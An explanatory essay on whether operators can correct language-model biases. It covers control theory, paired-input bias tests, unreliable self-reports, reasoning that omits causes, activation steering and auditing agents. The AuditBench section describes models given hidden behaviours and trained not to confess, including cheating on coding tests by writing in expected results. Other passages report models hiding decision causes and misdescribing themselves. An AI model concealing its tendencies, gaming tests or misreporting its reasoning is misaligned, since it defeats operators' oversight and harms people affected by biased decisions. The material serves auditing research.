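# Whether knowing a model's biases lets its operator correct them

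## What it would mean to control a model's bias

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to take in text and produce text. Organisations use such models to answer customers, summarise records and rank applications. The models' outputs often show biases, which are systematic tendencies that the task does not justify. A bias can be a preference for one demographic group or a habit of style, such as giving long answers where short ones would do.

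An organisation that deploys a model may learn about its biases from its own tests, records of past use, what the model writes about itself, or research into the model's internal workings. Knowing about a bias is different from being able to change the behaviour, though people often treat the two as the same. In *Seeing without knowing*, an article on how societies hold algorithms to account, Ananny and Crawford (2018) trace and argue against the habit of equating seeing a system with being able to govern it.

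### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a company receives two thousand applications for a bookkeeping job. It rents a language model from the firm that built it and tells the model to score each CV from 0 to 100. Recruiters interview applicants who score 70 or more.

Before it relies on the scores, the company runs a test. It takes 400 old CVs and makes two copies of each, alike in every word except the name at the top. One copy bears a name common in the north of the country, the other a name common in the south. The two copies form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. With northern names the CVs average 71 points, and with southern names 67. The company now knows that the model favours northerners, and by how much. It does not know how the name comes to affect the score, or whether a school or a sports club that hints at the same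 origin would have the same effect once the company deleted the names. (Researchers have put real models through hiring tasks much like this one, and have tried to correct them by instruction and by internal edits.)

The company in this example is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys a model for a task, usually without having trained it. The developer is the firm that trained the model and can alter it. A recruiter who opens the tool and reads the scores is a user. What each of them can do about the four points depends on their levers, which are the things they can change to alter the model's behaviour.

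A recruiter who uses a model to score applicants has few ways to control its bias. She can reword a request and, if the company allows it, disregard a score. The company has more options. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's input, and could add a line telling the model to ignore names. It decides what text reaches the model, so it could remove the names. It could also adjust the scores, send close cases to a second reader, switch to another model or drop the project.

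Only the developer can change the training data and the weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model turns input into output. Developers often change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. But some developers publish their weights, which gives an operator who runs the model on its own machines much of the developer's control over it. The company in the example rents access, so it can only send text and get text back.

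People in different roles also see different things. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, in which a model with a system prompt could pass through different internal states and still produce the same text. Whoever writes the prompt can then steer those states without the user being able to tell. A recruiter who reads only a model's scores may likewise be unable to tell how her employer has steered it.

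### What researchers can read and change inside a model

While a model processes a CV, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. For example, CVs with northern names might lie further along it than CVs with southern names. To read such a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a more elaborate tool, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each of which should correspond to one understandable concept, such as "southern surname".

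Steering is the attempt to act on such readings. Researchers add a direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model runs, and check whether the output changes. If the gap between northern and southern names shrinks, they still need to test whether the steering does more than a sham or random intervention of equal size, because a random one might also shrink the gap by scrambling all the scores.

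The chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer, is the easiest material to read. It is in plain language, and operators can read it without access to activations, although some developers show them only part of it or a summary.

### Transparency, control, and a system with two states

Transparency means the operator has access to true information about a model's tendencies and their causes. The company has partial transparency because it knows the tendency but not the cause. Control means the operator can move a named tendency to a chosen level and keep it there, without unacceptable side effects.

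Suppose the company wants the gap below half a point. A system prompt that closed the gap by making the model award 70 to everybody would not meet that definition, because the company could no longer use the scores to identify good bookkeepers. A correction would also fail if it worked on the 400 test CVs but not on next month's applicants, or if it stopped working when the developer updated the model.

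Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, precisely distinguishes determining a system's state from changing it. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. It is controllable if its inputs can move it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. The Rutgers University lecture chapter *Controllability and Observability* dates both concepts to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1960.

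A very small system shows how the properties separate. Its state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. At each step an engineer can feed in an input u, and a gauge shows an output y:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

In matrix form this is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) and y(t) = C x(t), with A = diag(0.5, 0.9), B = (1, 0)ᵀ and C = (1, 1). At each step, x₁ keeps half its value and receives the input, x₂ keeps nine tenths of its value, and the gauge shows only the sum of x₁ and x₂.

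Can the engineer find out x₂ from the gauge? Let the system start at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 10, with no input. The gauge reads 14, and one step later it reads 2 + 9 = 11. The engineer does not know the starting values but does know the rules, and so has two equations:

x₁ + x₂ = 14

0.5 x₁ + 0.9 x₂ = 11

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.4 x₂ = 4, so x₂ = 10 and x₁ = 4. The general test uses the observability matrix, whose rows are C and CA, here (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.9). The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows. The determinant here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is not zero, so the rank is 2. Because the rank equals the number of states, two readings are always enough to find x₁ and x₂.

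The engineer cannot move x₂. The controllability matrix has the columns B and AB, here (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which point the same way, so its rank is 1. No input enters the equation for x₂, either directly or through x₁. Whatever the engineer does, x₂ is 9 after one step and about 3.5 after ten. Rutgers University gives a shortcut that shows this without calculation. When A is diagonal and its diagonal entries all differ, observability requires every entry of C to be non-zero, and controllability requires the same of B. C meets this condition, but B does not, because its second entry is zero.

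Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives a physical example of such a system, an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor matched in a certain way. One combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the voltage but doesn't affect the current, while another affects the current but doesn't respond to the voltage. He proves that the state of any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether inputs can move them and whether outputs depend on them. x₂ belongs to the part that is observable but uncontrollable. Controllability depends only on A and B, and observability only on A and C. A better gauge changes C, which has no effect on controllability, so no improvement in measurement will let the engineer move x₂.

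How much this matters depends on the system. Here x₂ shrinks by itself, so a patient engineer could leave it alone. If the 0.9 were 1.1, x₂ would grow from 10 to about 26 in ten steps, and the engineer could follow its growth exactly on the gauge.

The engineer cannot move x₂ but can still change the gauge's reading. Starting again from 4 and 10, an input of −11 makes x₁ equal to −9 at the next step, when x₂ is 9, so the gauge shows zero. Further inputs hold it there. The engineer needs the values of x₁ and x₂ to calculate these inputs, so knowing them is useful here. But the inputs do not change x₂, and a second gauge that showed x₁ − x₂ would now read −18, where without the input it would have read −7. Similarly, an operator's correction may bring one score to the desired level and push another measure further off.

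This example is an analogy. A language model is not a linear system, nobody can write down its A, B and C, and a bias is a pattern across many outputs, whereas x₂ is a single number. A developer can also retrain the model, which amounts to rebuilding the machine. The example proves only that someone can know a quantity completely and still be unable to control it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with language models.

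Some researchers have applied this vocabulary directly to language models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads the model to that sentence almost surely within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies which outputs a prompt of limited length can produce. In tests on Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, all small by present standards, such prompts could produce even some tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models had rated among the least likely. Prompts can therefore change a model's output more than its ordinary behaviour would suggest. The company's problem is harder in one respect, because it needs a single system prompt that keeps an average difference small across two thousand CVs, rather than a prompt that forces one particular word.

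### Where people disagree

One view is that understanding the cause of a bias makes a targeted correction possible. Suppose the company discovers why southern names lower scores by four points: the model discounts certificates from southern colleges, and when a CV doesn't make clear where the applicant qualified, it assumes that an applicant with a southern name has such a certificate. The company can then ask applicants where they qualified and tell the model how to treat each certificate. Without that discovery, it might add four points to every southerner's score, even where a clear CV meant the name had made no difference. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the insides of models, where finding the components behind an unwanted behaviour could allow a repair that leaves the rest intact, but it describes such repairs as not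 yet fully practical.

Ananny and Crawford belong to a more suspicious tradition, which holds that disclosure without power only looks like control. On their reading, the ideal of transparency rests on the assumptions that observing a system yields insight, that insight yields the knowledge needed to govern it, and that whoever has this knowledge will act on it. They list ten ways in which this can fail. Disclosure can lack any connection to power. The trade in personal data, for example, has withstood calls for openness, partly because nobody can easily trace a piece of data to its origin once brokers have sold it on. Even full access may not produce understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could inspect the whole system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Disclosure can also go out of date, because the system may have changed since its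 code and training data were disclosed.

These cases are good evidence that seeing how a system works is not enough to control it, though Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing can give insight and prompt further inquiry. Their argument is mainly about the public, which is outside the system, while an operator can at least rewrite a system prompt or stop using the model. Their warning applies most clearly to the company if it publishes the four-point gap, changes nothing, and presents the publication as its remedy.

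Explaining a bias may matter little for correcting it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any information about where the heat escapes. In the same way, the company could measure the gap, change the system prompt, and repeat until the gap was small enough. Orgad and colleagues, despite their hopes, cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than methods that use knowledge of the models' internals. But this approach corrects only what somebody measures. A company that tests only names may bring the name gap to zero and never learn of a gap between schools.

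No one in this debate denies that the company should measure the gap again after a correction. The disagreement is about whether a correction based on the cause works better than one found by trial and error. An experiment can settle this case by case, by trying each correction and comparing the remaining gap and the side effects.

### What a human overseer needs

Lawmakers have often responded to the risks of such systems by requiring that a person supervise them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, demands human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when oversight of this kind is effective, taking its purpose to be the reduction of risk. They propose that it is effective if and only if the overseer has:

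- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they must decide;
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which here means that they want to reduce the risk.

All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

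Suppose the company shows every recruiter the four-point gap on a screen and calls this oversight. Transparency supplies only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues place explanations of outputs, inherently transparent algorithms and log files under that condition alone. The screen gives recruiters only part of this access, because epistemic access in their sense also includes knowing which interventions exist and what each would do. A recruiter could know that the gap is four points and still have no idea whether a stricter system prompt would halve it or double it.

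Causal power has to come from somewhere else. Overseers lack it if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that nobody in the workplace takes into account. A comment box beside each score would be a pseudo-option if no one read the comments. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest, it may be enough that the overseer can overrule a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. The company could meet that requirement without access to the model's activations, but it would still have to check that recruiters' decisions, taken together, narrowed the gap.

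Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person and the job. Attention drifts when the work is dull. Sterz and colleagues also describe a conflict that could arise in this company: a manager must reduce unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but the only available way to reduce unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. If the scores are biased, they are part of the reason those people look less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which covers the same four conditions, recommends giving overseers stimulating work and real autonomy, but says that design may not stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

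The conditions also bear on blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. By that standard, a recruiter who can see the gap but cannot change it is not responsible for it, whatever her job description says, while the managers who could change the system prompt may well be. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment whose participants seem to have felt similarly. Those who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one, and also felt they had known less.

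## How a tendency is found and named, and how often the name is right

Before an operator can correct a bias, somebody has to find and name it. The company that screens job applicants chose the name "favours northerners" after comparing two versions of each CV. Names can also come from the model's answers about itself, the reasoning it writes before a decision, readings of its activations, or an investigator agent, a second model that examines the first. The operator tries to change whatever the name describes, so if the name is wrong, they may write an instruction against something the model was not doing and leave the real tendency in place.

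### Counterfactual pairs

A test with counterfactual pairs gives the model inputs that differ in only one feature, so any difference in its decisions that is too large to be chance must come from that feature. The test does not rely on what the model writes about itself, and anyone who can send the model text can run it.

But someone has to think of the feature first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this. It reads 30 sample applications and lists features that could plausibly sway a decision. For each feature, the model rewrites many applications twice, once to bring the feature out and once to remove it. A further check discards features whose rewrites changed something else.

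The model under test then decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed. If the feature makes no difference, changes in one direction should be about as common as changes in the other. McNemar's test gives the probability that an imbalance at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance. The researchers require stronger evidence for each feature when they test more of them, because some would otherwise pass by chance.

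Arcuschin and colleagues ran this procedure on seven models from 2025, which decided on job interviews, loans and university places. They found familiar gender and racial biases, and some biases that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as two Gemma models' preference for loan applications written in a formal tone. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group.

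To test the procedure, the researchers also wrote biases into one model's system prompt and told the model to hide them. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction of all 34 right. In five repeated runs on one model's loan decisions, it found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English four times. A positive result therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, but a negative one deserves less because the procedure cannot find a bias that the language model did not propose, and its strict thresholds miss small effects.

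Even when a test finds a tendency, the operator can misname it. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants whose CVs mentioned Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. A follow-up test suggested that the preference had an ethnic or cultural component, beyond any general preference for multilingual applicants. If so, "prefers people who speak Spanish" is an incomplete name, and telling the model to ignore language skills could leave part of the bias in place. Pairs show which words in the input make a difference, but the operator still has to work out what the model infers from them. In the company's case, a southern name might lower the score because of the region itself or because it suggests a poorer family. More pairs can separate these explanations, for example by keeping the name and changing the home town.

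### Testing a name by its predictions

A tendency's name can be checked because it implies predictions about inputs nobody has tried yet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE around this idea.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when someone enters 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range, treating "max" as the upper limit. The investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, then changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", and the error appeared in just 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the error back, while other neutral names did not. "Misled by the parameter names" is a good name for this error because it predicts when the error will occur.

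CHIVE does the same for thousands of behaviours, most of them from real conversations. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and Opus picks out behaviours that look unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, in which it edits the prompt and collects new responses. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

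Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured outcomes as truth. They use these outcomes to write claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They can then score any source of explanations by whether it helps someone tell the true claims from the false.

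An operator with access to the model can run the edit and look at the result. The test is useful for judging how far to trust other sources when nobody has run the experiment or no clean experiment exists.

### Asking the model about itself

The company could ask the model whether it favours northerners. This is easy and gives an answer in plain language, but such answers have little to do with behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models descriptions of situations and compared what they reported about themselves with what they did. The correlation was +0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher, at +0.22, when the models had to choose between two situations. Direct reports also understated harmful behaviour, and the models almost always denied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Asking about a generic subject instead of the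 model itself removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to +0.16.

Earlier researchers borrowed their questionnaires from human personality tests, which may have made models' self-reports less accurate. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers were consistent. He then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-reports and these ratings was 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The partial exception was wordiness, at 0.40. An operator may therefore learn something by asking a model whether it is wordy, but very little by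 asking about most other habits.

Contreras also found that models' self-reports of how responsive they were agreed fairly well with the judgements of other language models (0.53) but much less with those of people (0.18). When an operator uses one model to check another, agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Those correlations come from comparing models with each other, but an operator usually wants to know about one model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) examined each model separately and found no consistent relationship between self-ratings and behaviour either. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower scores on behaviour.

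Explanations of a particular decision may be more informative than general self-descriptions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model tried to predict how the first would answer a changed version of a question. The first model's explanation of its original answer improved these predictions for every model in the study. The paper also reports that models benefit from privileged access, meaning information about themselves that no outside observer has.

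Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. A model with inside information should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did. They report that another group did find privileged access with the same two models on a narrower task, and they are unsure why the results differ. The disagreement matters little to an operator, because the training brought both a small and a large Qwen model only about level with an outside model, Opus 4.8, that saw only the transcript.

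In one test, a user describes a quarrel, says who they think was in the wrong, and asks the model to judge. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would have changed without the user's opinion. Without training, Qwen3-8B answered yes essentially every time and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time, regardless of the truth, so the answers were useless. After training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. Qwen3.5-397B still correctly answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

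### The reasoning a model writes

A chain of thought seems more promising than a self-report because the model writes it before the decision, so the causes of the decision might appear in it, and some do. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, one race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In admissions, Grok's responses sometimes openly cited an applicant's background as a reason to offer a place. An operator who read that reasoning would be able to identify the tendency without running a test.

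More often the cause is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion than when it gave a majority one. In the pairs where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it wrote that the applicant's debts were too high for the income and refused the loan. In the other version, with identical finances, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed those same debts. Each rationale looks reasonable alone. A loan officer who read only the refusal would name the cause as debt and might adjust the rule about debt, which would do nothing about religion. (Researchers have found similarly hidden biases in the reasons that models give for hiring decisions.)

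Other experiments had similar results. Researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Apart from the final attribution, the two chains of thought were 96% as similar as chains that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed along with its answer.

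Training a model specifically to reason may not make it disclose more of its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one such model, QwQ-32B, with a related model that had not had this training. On loan decisions, the two had the same number of hidden biases, though not the same ones. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show whether the result holds generally. An operator can reasonably treat a cause that appears in the reasoning as worth testing, but a cause's absence from the reasoning is no evidence that it didn't affect the decision.

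### Readings of a model's internals

Reading a model's activations avoids relying on the model's own account of itself. But a neuron, direction or sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to some property has no name until a person or another model gives it one.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how naming a tendency can go wrong. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here and the English sentence doesn't specify one, so the model has to choose, and it uses the masculine "el". Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. In the model's training data, all doctors were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron is therefore active both when a sentence is about a doctor and when it is about a man, so "doctor" and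 "male" fit equally well as its name.

The two names call for different corrections. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias, and the developer should weaken the link between the neuron and the masculine article. If it stands for "male", the neuron only encodes the gender of the person in the sentence. Weakening the link could then make the model mistranslate sentences that explicitly describe a man. Any bias would have to come from an earlier step, where the model inferred that the doctor was male.

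More data like the training data can't settle which name is right, because the two properties always occur together in it. Someone has to write sentences where they don't, such as ones about a male nurse or a doctor referred to as "she". Lee and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, since the features they produce depend on their training text. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but stopped working as a refusal feature when the model processed ordinary web text.

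Karvonen and colleagues tested how much readings of this kind help with natural behaviours. They gave Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim about an edit, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the activations of Gemma-3-27B: a sparse autoencoder; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation; or an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. They scored the predictions by the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

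Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not improve with the tools either, and the written descriptions lowered Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654. Neither changing the number of tool calls nor using better prompts helped.

The reason seems to be that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the written descriptions stated the causal link in only 3. Without that link, a description can mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up a video streamer's goals and entered the name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor answered correctly when it had only the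 transcript. When it also had the activation descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it concluded that the model was naming a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

These results cover behaviours whose causes researchers could isolate by editing a prompt, and tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

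### Even decisions, uneven internals

The readings can also reveal a difference where the decisions show none. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3-12B decide on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same finances, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It decided differently within only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a split consistent with chance by McNemar's test.

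The average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the model's layers (the successive steps in which it processes text) and almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added this difference to the activations of 32 approved applications with White names. In the middle layers, at the highest strength, this turned almost all the approvals into denials. Subtracting it from the activations of approved applications with Black names had little effect, and neither change turned many denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, which also made even-handed decisions, the decisions on Black names were easier to flip. Steering Llama-3.1-8B in this way mostly produced incoherent output.

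If a bias is a tendency in outputs, the first model has no racial bias under this prompt. Any model that processes names will have somewhat different activations for different names, and those differences may be necessary for harmless tasks such as addressing a letter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

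The steering result is also weaker than it first appears. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, and the push that flipped nearly every decision was 40 times that difference, far more than applicants' names produce. As a control, the researchers steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, and the paper does not report scaling them up to equal size. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the strength of the push and not from race. The direction's name may also be wrong, because the direction captures everything that separates the two lists of names, which may include class or region. When the researchers looked for features about race with sparse autoencoders, they found none.

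Their evidence from prompts matters more to an operator. They had a second model search for system prompts that never mentioned race but would lower approvals for Black names and leave those for White names unchanged. The best prompt in one run produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names, but it told the model to take the applicant's name into account. A prompt from another run did not mention names, and told the model to favour careers and addresses that matched those of the lender's most stable customers and to be strict with everybody else. Approvals were 15.6% for White names and 7.8% for Black names. In a further run, whose prompt also did not mention names, the gap was under two percentage points.

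A real lender could write a prompt like the one about careers and addresses without thinking about race. So the sensible reading is that Gemma-3-12B was even-handed with the original instructions but biased with some others. The internal difference suggests that the even result may not hold with other prompts, so an operator should repeat the paired test whenever the prompt changes.

### Investigator agents

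All the methods so far need a person to decide what to test or where to look. An investigator agent does that work too. Given access to a model and some tools, it talks to the model, follows up on anything odd, and returns a list of suspected tendencies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a list includes the tendency the model actually has.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They trained half the models on examples of the behaviour and the other half on documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each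 one. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues many pieces of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
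| User sampling with a helper | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues answers whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations by an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A direction associated with honest answers, added to the model's activations | 22.3% |

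The helper is another model that writes many varied inputs, runs them and passes the results to the investigator. Without the helper, the same three techniques did not improve the investigator's results, and success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%. The best tools therefore did not need access to activations.

Success depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned it from documents, the easiest kind, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from examples, the hardest. An operator rarely knows which kind a new model resembles.

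Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can turn up good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it, one of which is that agents neglect their tools. When text completion was available without the helper, the investigator never tried it in two thirds of the runs. When the investigator had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

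A tool can also distract the agent from better work. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. As a result, they identified one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but identified another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs instead of 60. Honesty steering did even worse, because the steered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, and the investigator pursued those.

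The remaining reason is that investigators can misinterpret good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth, but the investigators followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigators called it sycophancy. An operator who accepted that name would tell the model to disagree with users more often, and its enthusiasm could still rise during each conversation.

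The tools did help in some cases. Ordinary chat almost never exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

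The success rates may overstate or understate how well an operator could identify a tendency. A success means that one guess in ten was right, and an operator with no answer key would have to test all ten. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a planted behaviour can show up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. This may be why reading activations helped with some of the models in *AuditBench* and with none of the claims from CHIVE. On the other hand, a stronger model might do better, since Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest available even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

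The two groups seem to disagree about which part is hard. Sheshadri and colleagues say it is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that checking one is easy. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a strong model can usually guess the cause of a strange behaviour. They took four published cases in which researchers had found the cause by reading activations, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts.

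But the tasks differ, because Karvonen's models had to explain a strange behaviour that had already been identified, while the investigators in *AuditBench* had to discover that there was one. An operator with a customer's complaint can ask a capable model for likely causes and test each with paired inputs. An operator who has just received a model and wants to know what might be wrong with it has the harder task.

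## What logs and disclosures tell an operator

An operator who has used a model for some months also has logs of what it did with real inputs. The developer may also provide documents, such as test results or the text of a system prompt. An operator can read both without access to the model's activations, and much of the law on biased AI systems requires that such material be kept or shared.

### What a deployment log can hold

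A deployment log is a file with an entry for each use of the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists the usual contents as inputs, outputs, times, calls to other software, model versions and errors. The company that screens job applicants could record more, and each field would help answer a different question.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
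|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which CVs did the model score, and with what instructions? | How it would have scored other versions of them |
| Outputs | Do scores differ between groups, and is the gap growing? | Why they differ |
| Probabilities | How close was each decision to going the other way? | Whether the decision was right |
| Reasoning text | Did the model mention a cause worth testing? | Causes that it did not mention |
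| Model version and system prompt | Did the gap change after an update? | Whether the applicants changed too |
| Human overrides | How often did recruiters change the result, and for whom? | Whether they looked at the cases they left alone |

The company can compare northerners with southerners only if it records names, home towns or other details that indicate which group each applicant belongs to. If it deletes these details to protect applicants' privacy, it may no longer be able to check whether the model treats the two groups equally.

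*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log contents are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who decides and who checks. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly wants evidence of human oversight to include a named reviewer, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Without such records, a month with no overrides could mean that the recruiters agreed with every score or that none of them read the CVs.

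Logs are good for finding out how common something is and whether it is changing. Only the log shows how many of this month's applicants scored so close to 70 that the four points lost for a southern name decided the outcome. One developer used records of real traffic to trace its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, lists detecting such changes among the uses of a log. It also lists identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, but a log can't do that alone. A log shows which inputs came before the behaviour, and something else about those cases may have caused it.

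### Why a gap in the log may not be a bias

Suppose the log shows that the model accepted 50% of northern applicants and 45% of southern ones. Suppose also that it accepts 60% of applicants who have a bookkeeping certificate and 40% of those who don't, whatever their names. If half the northerners and a quarter of the southerners have the certificate, the expected rates are:

north: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 40% = 50%

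south: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%

The certificate accounts for the whole gap, and the names have no effect. An operator could just as easily miss a real bias. If three quarters of the southerners had the certificate, the model should accept 55% of them. A bias that lowered their rate by five points would bring it to 50%, the same as for northerners, and the log would show no gap.

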